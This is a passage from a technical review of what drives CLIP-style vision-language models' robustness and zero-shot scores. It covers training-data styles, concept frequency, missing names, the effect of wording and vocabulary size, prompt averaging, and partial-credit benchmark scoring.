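
slope = [cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂] / [cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁]

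where the cosines measure how well the training direction matches each test, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how clearly the categories stand out from the noise in the two test sets. The number of training images cancels out, which is why more data from the same source does not change the slope. Combining two datasets gives a direction between theirs, and so a slope between theirs. Real networks are far more complicated, but the formula reproduces both observations.

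This seems to contradict the idea that diversity makes CLIP robust. However, each of the six sources already contained many visual styles, so mixing them changed the proportions of those styles more than it added new ones. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled the styles directly. They added paintings, clip art, infographics, quick doodles and sketches to a base of photographs while keeping the size of the training set about the same. They then tested each model on sketches of a fixed group of categories:

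| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and the four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Photographs and sketches of other categories on the test's name list | 19.2 |
| The same, plus the four other styles | 28.1 |
| All styles, with sketches only of categories not on the list | 36.9 |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested categories | 44.3 |

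Variety of style clearly helps, even when the training data contains no sketches. But the model still scores 14 points below one trained on sketches of the tested categories, and variety hardly helped with quick doodles. Surprisingly, adding sketches of some categories on the list made the model slightly worse at sketches of the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut, treating any sketch as one of the categories it had seen sketched in training. The improvement to 36.9 per cent when the training sketches showed categories that were never possible answers supports this.

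Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures, and these became more robust as the styles became more varied, as Fang and colleagues would expect. But the CLIP models were consistently more robust, which suggests that language has some effect. One possible reason is that some captions named the style ("a sketch of a dog"), which a category label leaves out. The training images still seem to have the larger influence, but the case against language improving robustness is weaker than it seemed in 2022.

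### Removing near-copies and removing a whole style

Web collections contain many images that resemble the test images. About 3.1 per cent of ImageNet Sketch's images have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04 per cent in ImageNet's training set. CLIP is also more accurate on sketches that resemble its training images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that CLIP classified 69 per cent of sketches correctly when LAION contained a copy, and 35 per cent when even the closest training image was quite different.

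To test whether similar images cause the robustness, they set out to make LAION no closer to the test sets than ImageNet is. They measured the similarity s of two images by the cosine between their CLIP vectors. For each test image t, they removed every LAION image x that was closer to it than any ImageNet training image:

remove x if s(t, x) > max s(t, x′), with x′ ranging over ImageNet's training images

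The experiments started from LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, combined with ImageNet's training images. Matching on ImageNet Sketch removed 8.3 million images, and retraining on the rest lowered accuracy on sketches from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. Matching on ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million and lowered accuracy there from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent. These losses are small. The trend for ImageNet-trained models predicts only about 14 per cent on sketches for a model with this ImageNet accuracy, so some 30 points of CLIP's advantage remained after the closest images were removed.

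The procedure removed sketches of dogs that resembled the test set's sketches of dogs, but it left sketches of many other things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim to have tested CLIP on an unfamiliar style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, removed the whole style from the training data. The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases, mostly according to whether the picture kept fine texture. They trained classifiers on these labels and used them to extract 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions from LAION-200M. They also cleaned the test sets, because several of the supposedly pure ones mixed photographs and drawings.

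The table gives the average accuracy of CLIP models on the cleaned test sets, in per cent. Each model trained on 57 million images.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random selection from LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions, and its effective robustness on them dropped sharply. The ratio of the performance of the model trained only on natural images to that of the ordinary model stayed about the same from 4 million training images to 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore argue that the result should also hold for much larger datasets, though they did not have enough clean data to check.

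The two papers draw opposite conclusions about whether CLIP is robust because its training images resemble the test images. The first concludes that this similarity is not the main reason, while the second attributes CLIP's apparent robustness to renditions largely to training on renditions. Their measurements are compatible, however, because the first study's training set still contained many renditions. The researchers in the second study ran their new classifiers on it and found that renditions made up at least 6.4 per cent. Removing the nearest matches has little effect because a model can learn about sketches in general from the millions that remain, as the results of Kempf and colleagues also suggest. A model trained without the remaining renditions has far less to learn from, but its accuracy of 17.8 per cent is still well above guessing among hundreds of categories, so some of what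 CLIP learns from photographs does carry over to drawings.

This explanation covers only part of CLIP's robustness. On the altered sets made of photographs (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), the natural-only model had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Drawings in the training data therefore cannot explain why CLIP can recognize a chair lying on its side. LAION may also contain many oddly placed chairs, but they would be hard to filter out because there is no clear boundary between usual and unusual viewpoints, as there is between most photographs and most drawings.

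### Common concepts and rare ones

The experiments so far changed how objects look. CLIP's accuracy also differs greatly between one kind of object and another, and here the number of training examples is a good predictor. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests. For each one they counted the training pairs in which a word search found the concept in the caption and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. Across CLIP models trained on four collections of 3 million to 400 million pairs, average accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

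accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of matching pairs, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Suppose b is 10 percentage points. Going from 100 examples of a concept to 1,000 then adds 10 points, and the next 10 points take another 9,000 examples. In the view of Udandarao and colleagues, this means that CLIP's results on standard tests do not deserve the name "zero-shot", since the models had met most of the concepts during training.

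The trend could have been a side effect of similarity, because a collection with more pictures of foxes is also more likely to contain one that resembles a test picture. Udandarao and colleagues therefore tested a model trained without the 50 million LAION-200M images closest to the test sets. Its accuracy was much lower, but the linear trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated pairs, which had a quite different distribution of concepts.

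These are still correlations, averaged over groups of concepts, and rare concepts may be hard for other reasons. The same team built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as wormsnakes and tropical kingbirds, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Tropical kingbirds are uncommon in web captions but also look much like other kingbirds, and the comparison with ImageNet does not separate the effect of rarity from that of resemblance.

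Changing how often concepts appear in training is a better test of whether frequency affects accuracy. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a training method that samples rare concepts from LAION-400M more often. After 1.28 billion training samples, counting repeats, its model beat a comparison model trained on twice as many samples on rare ImageNet categories, and it lost almost nothing on common ones. This supports a causal role for frequency. But some very common categories had low accuracy and did not fit the straight line, so frequency is not the only factor.

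The content of captions seems to matter for attributes as well as objects. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) reports that models trained on LAION-400M generally did better on the kinds of attribute its captions often mention, and worse on less-mentioned ones such as texture. If captions rarely use the word "rough", a contrastive model gets little training signal to connect it with rough surfaces, even when the images show them clearly.

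Two studies of pictures that contain two objects appear to disagree. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that the separate training frequencies of the two objects are enough to predict CLIP's accuracy on the combination. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the pairing matters too. They measured it with pointwise mutual information,

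PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

which is high when two words appear together in captions more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. On artificial images of concept pairs, PMI correlated with accuracy at 0.97, and accuracy differed by 14 per cent between the most and least typical pairings. Both can be right. Separate frequencies may explain most of the variation between common and rare objects, while an unusual partner still makes a common object harder to recognise.

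Concept frequency and style are not directly competing explanations. ImageNet and ImageNet Sketch have the same 1,000 categories, so how often "banana" occurs in captions cannot explain why a model recognises bananas in one set and misses them in the other. The number of banana sketches in the training data might explain it. LAION-Natural can be read as an experiment that removes almost all such combinations of concept and style while keeping plenty of banana photographs.

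### Names missing from the captions

In 2025, *Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, introduced LAION-Beyond, a test that covers the extreme case of rare concepts, those with no examples. It includes 674 concepts whose names do not occur in LAION-400M's captions and 324 whose names do. Both groups cover the same nine subject areas, including insects, landmarks, food and Pokémon, and together they contain about 157,000 images.

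Chen and colleagues first checked whether CLIP's image encoder could tell the absent concepts apart without using any names. They grouped the images by their vectors and measured how well the groups matched the true categories. The score was 63.1 per cent for absent concepts and 68.2 per cent for present ones, a modest difference. When the model chose among names, it did far worse on the absent concepts. The image encoder had placed pictures of an unfamiliar beetle close together, but the text encoder had not placed the beetle's name near them. To fix this, Chen and colleagues propose adjusting only the text vectors for the new names, using a few labelled examples of each.

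Their results on larger collections are harder to interpret. The raw gap nearly disappeared for models trained on LAION-2B, and models trained on LAION-5B did better on the absent concepts than on the present ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that more data does not guarantee that a model will connect a missing name to its images. The reversal shows at least that models can sometimes recognize concepts whose names are missing. The results may differ partly because the list of absent concepts changes with each collection, since a name missing from 400 million captions often appears among 5 billion. Some absent names are also new phrases made of familiar words, which a text encoder may be able to interpret.

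Assistants that combine an image encoder with a language model have a similar weakness. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes experiments with LLaVA, an open design in which a small adapter passes image vectors to a language model. The researchers chose concepts, such as zebras, that the image encoder and the language model could each handle separately, and removed them from the paired data used to train the combined model. In every set-up, the finished model failed to detect the missing concepts. One of the encoders had trained only on images, so it could not have already learned the connection from captions. Commercial assistants train on far more paired data, which is unlikely to lack something as common as zebras but could still lack rarer objects.

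### Why "unseen" is hard to establish

Each of these experiments depends on knowing what is in the training data. Hundreds of millions of images are too many to inspect by eye, so researchers use models to do it, often CLIP itself. The pruning study used CLIP vectors to measure which images were similar, and fine-tuned CLIP models separated photographs from drawings for LAION-Natural. Those classifiers were set so that about 98 per cent of the images they accepted in a trial were correct. If the same rate held for the full collection, roughly a million of LAION-Natural's 57 million images would not be natural images. The strict setting also discarded more than half of the genuine natural images.

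Captions are also an unreliable record of what a collection contains. Udandarao and colleagues found no concept shared by the picture and its caption in 5 per cent of LAION-400M's pairs and 36 per cent of YFCC-15M's. LAION-Beyond can therefore guarantee only that an object's name is absent from LAION-400M's captions, and pictures of the object may still be in the collection. A photograph of a rare beetle may well be there with the caption "visitor in my garden", and the image encoder would have learned from it.

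*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) uses "unlearning", further training meant to remove what CLIP has learned about a chosen style, to simulate a style that was not in its training data. This takes much less compute than retraining, but it is difficult to confirm that everything CLIP learned about the style is gone.

Another approach is to invent images that the web is unlikely to contain. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that web datasets are full of blurred and compressed images, so ImageNet-C no longer tests models on unfamiliar distortions. They designed six kinds of distortion meant to be new to the models, and the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers on them. Poor transfer from photographs to drawings therefore does not mean that models will fail on every unfamiliar kind of image.

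## How the list of names changes the score

Adding or rewording names in a test can change a model's accuracy even when the model and the photographs stay the same, so an accuracy figure applies to the model and the list of names together.

### Adding names step by step

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, measured how accuracy falls as the list grows. Their main dataset, CIFAR100, has small photographs in 100 categories, arranged in 20 groups of five. The insect group, for example, contains bee, beetle, butterfly, caterpillar and cockroach. They first tested CLIP on each group separately, so that it chose among only five names. The average over the N groups is their baseline:

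Acc-C = (1/N) Σᵢ Acc(Vᵢ)

They then enlarged the list one group at a time, in two ways. To measure extensibility, they added each group's images along with its names and averaged the accuracy over all the steps:

Acc-E = average over random orders of (1/N) Σᵢ Acc(V₁ ∪ … ∪ Vᵢ)

To measure stability, they kept the images of a single group V and added the names of the other M groups as distractors:

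Acc-S(V) = average over random orders of (1/M) Σᵢ Acc(V | V ∪ W₁ ∪ … ∪ Wᵢ)

Here Acc(V | V ∪ W) is the accuracy on V's images when the list also contains the names in W. The overall figure, Acc-S, averages over every choice of V. Ren and colleagues repeated the procedure on groups of ImageNet categories and on whole datasets merged together. These are the results for one of OpenAI's CLIP models, in per cent:

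| Vocabularies | Acc-C | Acc-E | Acc-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, 20 groups of 5 names | 79.7 | 72.6 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet animals, 17 groups of 4 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet merged | 74.7 | 56.6 | 43.3 |
| Flowers, pets and cars merged | 72.3 | 69.6 | 72.3 |

Acc-E and Acc-S are averages over all the steps, so they understate how far accuracy has fallen once the list is complete. Another CLIP model classified 81.2 per cent of the insects correctly when the list had five names and 57.0 per cent when it had all 100.

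Adding names to the list almost always lowers stability. A new name can score higher than the right one, but it cannot correct a wrong answer, because the name that beat the right one is still on the list. Only the size of the drop is informative, and it depends heavily on which names are added. Adding pets and cars to a list of flowers did not lower stability at all, but merging CIFAR10 with ImageNet lowered it considerably, partly because the model then had to choose between "cat" and "tiger cat".

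Similar names do so much harm because CLIP's preferences are slight. On CIFAR100, the median gap between the similarity of the right name and that of the best wrong one was only 0.005. Ren and colleagues blame text vectors that lie too close together. They measure the crowding by

ℓ = log E[exp(−2‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖²)]

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the text vectors of two descriptions, and a lower value means that the vectors are more spread out. Crowding cannot be the whole explanation, though. SLIP, a variant of CLIP trained on less data, has much more widely spread text vectors (−2.86 against −0.97), yet its extensibility on CIFAR100 was 12.8 points below its baseline, compared with 7.1 for the CLIP model in the table.

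Using labelled examples to adapt CLIP to a task does not remove the problem. In *Vocabulary Scaling Law*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several adapted models on rare species while increasing the number of distractor names from 20 to 400. The most stable existing method lost about 15 points. Their method, which accounts for distractor names during training, lost no more than 2, but it assumes that developers can list the possible names in advance.

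### One photograph, ten names and then an eleventh

Suppose a photograph shows a car and the list contains the ten CIFAR10 names, which include "automobile", "truck" and "ship" but not "car". The similarities below are invented, with a gap of 0.005 between the first two names, and the temperature is again 0.01. The last two columns give the softmax probabilities before and after adding "car" to the list.

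| Name | Cosine similarity | Ten names | Eleven names |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.267 | – | 49.4% |
| automobile | 0.262 | 59.3% | 30.0% |
| truck | 0.257 | 36.0% | 18.2% |
| ship | 0.230 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| the other seven | 0.210 each | 2.3% in total | 1.2% in total |

With ten names the model answers "automobile", which matches the answer key. When "car" is added as an eleventh name, the model answers "car" and the benchmark marks it wrong. The image vector is the same, and so is the ratio between the probabilities of "automobile" and "truck". If the eleventh name had been "forklift", with the same similarity of 0.267, the score would have fallen by the same amount, but the model would have misidentified the object. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these two cases, but a scoring method that accepts synonyms would.

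The most dramatic result of Ren and colleagues has this ambiguity. They searched the nouns in WordNet, a large database of English words, for the three that would most reduce CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR10. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" lowered it by 52.7 points. They suggest that CLIP understands abstract words poorly, which is a reasonable explanation for "automobile insurance". But Equidae is the zoological family that includes horses, and any digital photograph could be called a bitmap, so some of the lost points may be defensible answers marked wrong. The three nouns are also a worst case, so the result matters most for a service that lets strangers add names to a shared list.

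### Rewording a single name

The score can also change when the list stays the same length but the names on it change. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same general design as CLIP, on ImageNet with several sets of names. It scored 81.1 per cent with the bare category names from WordNet and 83.5 per cent with names that OpenAI had rewritten to fit the images better and reduce ambiguity.

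Like "boxer", several of the original names have two senses. "Kite" is listed as a bird, "admiral" as a butterfly, and "ear" with the fruit and vegetables. The answer key can also be ambiguous. In the 2026 study described below, Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues matched German keywords from a photographic archive to an English thesaurus, and "Schiff" matched both "ship" and "nave", the central part of a church.

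Synonyms cause larger changes in detectors' scores. *SynCLIP* (2026) replaced COCO's category names with other expressions and measured average precision on the novel categories, those without labelled training boxes. One CLIP-based detector fell from 37.6 to 28.8 and another from 41.0 to 31.5. A third, trained to respond alike to different expressions for the same object, fell only from 43.6 to 39.2. However, its training covered all of COCO's categories, so the result does not show that it would do as well with synonyms for other objects. Part of each drop also reflects the fact that some replacements were worse names. "Striped horse" describes a zebra rather than naming it, and "vessel" covers much more than boats.

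Edits that don't change the meaning can also affect the results. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) tested image search and found that CLIP overreacts most to trivial edits, such as changes to punctuation and capital letters. The paper measured overreaction as the change in the search results divided by the distance the text vector moved, so adding a comma doesn't necessarily change the results more than changing the meaning does.

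Biological names give the clearest measurements, because a species usually has both a scientific and a common name. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition*, gave the same photographs to the same OpenCLIP model with each kind of name. They also tried using, for each species, whichever name occurs more often in the captions of LAION-400M, the model's training data. Accuracy is in per cent:

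| Test | Scientific names | Common names | More frequent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (200 birds) | 6.9 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Aves (200 birds) | 11.1 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| iNat (810 species of many kinds) | 9.2 | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| Flowers102 (102 flowers) | 77.3 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

On CUB200, the wording changes the score by 69 points. Parashar and colleagues attribute the poor results to scientific names that were rare or absent in the model's training data. For CUB200, rarity must matter more than absence, since 190 of its 200 scientific names occur in the captions. The flower results show that Latin is not a handicap in itself. *Species196* (2023) also found that common names worked best on its set of species. Both studies are three years old, and newer models may handle scientific names better.

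An object can also have more than one correct name, such as "fox" and the more specific "red fox", and the answer key may accept only one of them. *Benchmarking Zero Shot Recognition with Vision Language Models* (2024) tested models on coarse and fine labels and on more and less specific wording. It reports that all the models did much worse than the benchmark's developers had hoped.

The largest recent change in score from rewording comes from robotics. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, it succeeded every time when the instruction was "switch on the stove" but 2 per cent of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 points, and that of an older model, π0, by 19 points. Both models are policies, which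 choose actions rather than recognise objects, so a failure may arise anywhere between reading the instruction and moving the arm. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that robot policies can fail to follow an altered instruction even when researchers can still read the correct target from the model's internal vectors.

Watts and Cui also searched for large swings, so these examples are not typical. For π0.5, 44 per cent of the pairs of phrasings they tested showed a large swing on tasks the model had been fine-tuned on, compared with 5 per cent on other tasks. They suspect that fine-tuning led the model to memorise particular phrasings. CLIP had no such training on a few fixed commands, so the robot results are weak evidence about how much rewording affects a recogniser.

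### What prompt averaging repairs

The usual remedy for sensitivity to wording is to put each name into many templates, such as "a photo of a {name}" and "art of the {name}", and average the resulting text vectors. With T templates and a text encoder g, the vector for category c is

m_c = (1/T) Σₜ g(t(c)), then w_c = m_c / ‖m_c‖

where t(c) is the name inserted into template t. The second step rescales the average to length 1, as Kempf and colleagues did when they tested their CLIP models.

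A rough way to see why this helps is to split each text vector into a part that comes from the name and a part that comes from how the template affects it:

g(t(c)) ≈ n_c + e_{t,c}

Averaging over T templates leaves n_c unchanged. If the template effects point in unrelated directions, their average shrinks by a factor of about √T, or roughly 9 for 80 templates. Real template effects are partly alike, so averaging shrinks them less. In *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2025), using 80 templates raises one CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 66.9 to 68.6 per cent.

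Averaging mainly protects against an unlucky choice of template. In tests by Volkov and colleagues, seven single templates scored between 79.9 per cent ("a origami {name}") and 84.5 per cent ("itap of a {name}", internet shorthand for "I took a picture"). Averaging the seven templates together scored 85.0 per cent, higher than any single template. *MedP-CLIP* (2026) found that averaging gave steadier results on medical images, though a single template sometimes did better on a particular dataset.

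Averaging cannot repair an obscure or misleading n_c, because every template in the formula contains the same name. For example, "a photo of a kite" and "a bad photo of the kite" are both ambiguous. Averaging also does little about competing names. In the CIFAR100 experiment of Ren and colleagues, it reduced the gap between Acc-C and Acc-E from 7.1 points to 7.0.

Averaging over several synonyms is a way to make the score depend less on which name is chosen for a class. *Constrained Prompt Enhancement for Improving Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on a flower dataset varied markedly with the synonym chosen, and that a fuller set of descriptions consistently improved it. Its method raised average accuracy on ten datasets from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent, but it also changed how the model processes the images, so better names account for only part of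 that gain.

Choosing the best template for each category could in principle raise accuracy further. Volkov and colleagues calculated that perfect choices would bring SigLIP 2 to 90.0 per cent on ImageNet, but they needed the test labels to make them. For "polecat", the origami template scored 84 per cent and the next best scored 52, although ImageNet has no images of origami polecats. Only 32 per cent of the images labelled "polecat" are labelled correctly, so the origami template may have scored well because it matched the labelling errors.

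### An unknown concept or a badly chosen name

A category can score low even when the image encoder groups its objects well, because the text vector of the name may lie elsewhere, as with the missing names in LAION-Beyond. People often misread such a score as evidence that the model has not learned the concept. For the birds in CUB200, the same image vectors supported 76 per cent accuracy once the scientific names were replaced, so the image encoder cannot have caused most of the errors under those names. The text encoder's failure to recognise Latin names is still a limitation for anyone who has only a Latin checklist.

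*DEFTS* (2026) separates the two by replacing text vectors with labelled images. It projects the image vectors into the space that the text vectors span, averages the projected vectors for each category, and assigns a new image to the category with the nearest average. Better templates steadily raised ordinary zero-shot accuracy but hardly affected accuracy with the image averages, so the categories were about as separable with a poor template as with a good one. Better templates mostly moved the text vectors closer to the right images.

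Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues (2026), in *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures*, measured the image side and the name side separately for museum terms. They used three collections of historical photographs and searched them with CLIP. For each term with n images, they computed visual coherence, the average similarity between pairs of its image vectors:

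d = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i<j} cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

A second measure, alignment, is the similarity between a term's text vector and the centre of its images. Across terms, its rank correlation with how tightly the images clustered was −0.03, whereas the two measures should rise and fall together if CLIP had simply either learned a concept or not. The images for "featherwork" and "fishing tackle" clustered tightly, but the text vectors were far from their centres. The text vector for "generals" was near the centre of its images, but the images were scattered.

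The table gives the average quality of the search results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking:

| Images and name | German colonial archive | Catalan press photographs | FAIR Photos (European collections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight cluster, name nearby | 0.144 | 0.233 | 0.444 |
| Tight cluster, name far away | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.162 |
| Scattered images, name nearby | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.315 |
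| Scattered images, name far away | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.114 |

In two of the three collections, search scores were lowest for categories whose images were tightly clustered but far from their name. A search for "featherwork" misses the whole cluster, whereas if the images were scattered, a few might happen to lie near the name. Retraining on the collections raised the overall search score from 0.114 to about 0.25, mostly by bringing names closer to their images.

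Visual coherence only partly tests whether a model can recognise something. It compares a term's images with each other but not with images of other terms, so images of two similar crafts could form tight clusters in the same place. The study also measured searches through a collection, which is a different task from choosing one name per image.

A more direct check is to classify images without names. Volkov and colleagues gave each test image the most common label among the nine labelled ImageNet photographs closest to it. SigLIP 2 scored 86.6 per cent this way, against 85.1 with its best text prompts. On a subset with cleaner labels, the scores were 93.1 and 93.0, which suggests that the gain came partly from matching ImageNet's labelling habits. The check also needs many examples, since accuracy was only 46.6 per cent with one labelled photograph per category. A poor result from a few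 examples therefore does not prove that the image encoder is at fault.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a failure comes from the names or from the image encoder. When Parashar and colleagues replaced Latin names with common names in their iNat test, accuracy rose from 6.1 to 37.6 per cent on birds, but only from 2.9 to 9.8 per cent on insects. The image encoder may have been unable to tell the 264 insect species apart, or their common names may have been nearly as unfamiliar to the model as the Latin ones. Classifying the same insects from labelled photographs instead of names would help to decide between these explanations.

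## Scoring answers when an object has several right names

Most benchmarks use exact-match scoring, which accepts only the label in the answer key, so "red fox" counts as an error if the key has "fox". Researchers have proposed several replacements, and some of them change which model ranks first.

### What one reasonable answer costs

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP*, show a photograph of a tall building that their model labels "skyscraper". The answer key has "building", so the whole region would count as an error under the standard score for ADE20K, a benchmark of indoor and outdoor scenes with a label for each pixel. The photograph is their own, but they report that the problem is also common in ADE20K.

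Suppose a tiny test set has 2,000 pixels. The key assigns 1,000 of them to "building", 200 to "skyscraper" and 800 to "sky". The model agrees with the key everywhere except on one tower of 400 pixels, which the key calls "building" and the model calls "skyscraper":

| Category | Shared area | Combined area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| building | 600 | 1,000 | 0.60 |
| skyscraper | 200 | 600 | 0.33 |
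| sky | 800 | 800 | 1.00 |
| Mean | | | 0.64 |

The tower covers 20 per cent of the pixels but lowers the mean IoU by 36 points. Its pixels count as errors twice, once as missed building and once as false skyscraper. The skyscraper category's IoU falls the most because the category is small, and the mean weights all categories equally.

Liang and colleagues' other example is harder to excuse, because the model answers "road" where the answer key has "rail", and those words usually name different things. They do not count how many of the errors on ADE20K are defensible.

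In these tests, most of the lost points came from naming regions rather than drawing them. Given perfect masks, CLIP scored only 20.1 per cent mean IoU with ADE20K's 150 names. A segmenter's imperfect masks scored 66.5 per cent when paired with perfect names. Much of the naming problem came from real mistakes rather than right names being marked wrong. CLIP had rarely seen objects cut out against a blank background, and training it on such cut-outs helped to raise the full system's score from 21.8 to 29.6 per cent.

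The same system scored 9.0 when the list for the same images had 847 names. Overlapping names may be one reason, but the score of a segmenter trained on ADE20K's own labels also dropped, from 46.0 to 17.4. That segmenter could learn during training which names the annotators preferred, so a long list must also be hard for other reasons, such as rare categories.

### Partial credit for similar words

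Hao Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that segmentation scores should give partial credit when the model's name is similar to the key's. They compared eleven measures of word similarity, based on WordNet, text encoders or language models, and built modified versions of mean IoU and average precision. A simple rule of this kind, though not their exact formula, would change the tower example as follows, where s is the similarity between "building" and "skyscraper":

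IoU(building) = (600 + 400s) / 1,000

IoU(skyscraper) = 200 / (200 + 400(1 − s))

With an invented similarity of 0.8, these come to 0.92 and 0.71, and the mean rises from 0.64 to 0.88.

The score s depends only on the words. If the 400 pixels showed a row of bungalows, "skyscraper" would be wrong but would still score 0.88. Zhou and colleagues checked their similarity measures with a user study and accept that such judgements are partly subjective. Even when people in a user study find two words similar, both words may not fit a particular image.

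Similarity between words is also an unreliable guide to whether two things are of the same kind. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared common similarity measures with a taxonomy, a tree in which each category sits inside a broader one. The paper used 100,000 pairs of names to check whether each measure gave lower scores to names that were further from the right branch. Sentence-BERT, a widely used text encoder, had a rank correlation with the taxonomy of only 0.02 for species and 0.34 for a wider range of things, including food, cars and landmarks. The best measure, at 0.35 on both, used CLIP to compare the name with a photograph instead of with another name.

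Noack, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *SHOE*, apply partial credit to human-object interactions. Here the answer has two parts, a verb and an object, such as "ride motorcycle", along with boxes around the person and the object. Several language models rate the similarity of each pair of verbs and each pair of objects from 0 to 4. SHOE averages these ratings, puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines them:

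similarity = ½ · (verb similarity) + ½ · (object similarity)

For each annotated interaction, let t be its similarity to the closest prediction whose boxes also match. The usual counts of right and wrong answers then become fractions:

- True positives: the sum of t over the annotated interactions
- False negatives: the sum of 1 − t
- False positives: the sum of 1 − t over the matched predictions, plus 1 for each prediction that matches nothing

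Suppose the answer key lists "race motorcycle" and the model predicts "ride motorcycle" and a second interaction that matches nothing. If the verbs have a similarity of 0.75, then t = (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875. Recall is 0.875 and precision is 0.875/(0.875 + 0.125 + 1), or about 0.44. Exact matching would give zero for both.

SHOE compares dictionary senses instead of bare words, so two meanings of one verb do not count as the same. Matching the boxes also ensures that the model is describing the right person and object. But averaging the verb and object similarities is generous. If the model predicts "repair motorcycle" for someone riding one, it still gets 0.5 for the motorcycle even when the verbs have a similarity of 0. The geometric mean or the lower of the two similarities would give 0 here. Noack and colleagues considered both, but used the plain average to evaluate models.

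In its own user study, SHOE agreed with the average human rating 85.73 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 78.61 per cent of the time. An average smooths out individual raters' quirks, so it is easier to agree with than any one rater. The higher figure therefore does not show that SHOE scores answers better than a person does.

### Adding names to the answer key

Another approach is to improve the answer key. In 2024 Haiwen Huang and colleagues used a model to choose a more precise name for each annotated region in existing segmentation benchmarks. They found that the new names were also better for training. But each region still has one main name, so if the key changes from "building" to "skyscraper", exact matching counts "building" as wrong.

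Kassab, Morin and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLex3D*, instead collected many names for each object. Their benchmark covers 23 indoor scenes from three collections of 3D scans. Four people labelled each object, giving an average of 11 labels, and the benchmark sorts possible answers into four tiers:

| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | "Spectacles" for a pair of glasses |
| Depictions | "Tree" for a pillow with a picture of a tree |
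| Visually similar | "Goggles" for a pair of glasses |
| Clutter | The name of a neighbouring object |

Anything else is "incorrect", and parts of the scene that the system failed to reconstruct are "missing". The instructions to annotators put toys and figurines under depictions. A toy fox would therefore have "fox" as a depiction, which would avoid the question of whether toys count as foxes.

The tiers also help to explain errors that exact-match scoring would only mark as wrong. A large number of answers in the clutter tier suggests that a system has merged neighbouring objects, while a large number in the visually similar tier suggests that it cannot tell lookalikes apart.

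To score a system, Kassab and colleagues compare its vector for each point in the scene with a list of 1,000 to 3,000 words. They take the five closest words and assign the point to the best tier that any of them reaches. A second score uses the whole ranking of words. It checks whether synonyms come first, followed by depictions and visually similar names. On Replica, one of the three collections, the two scores order the systems very differently:

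| System | Share of points with a synonym in the top five | Mean ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptGraphs (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| HOV-SG | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| OpenScene | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| OpenMask3D | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| ConceptGraphs | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| ConceptFusion | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Kassab2024 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

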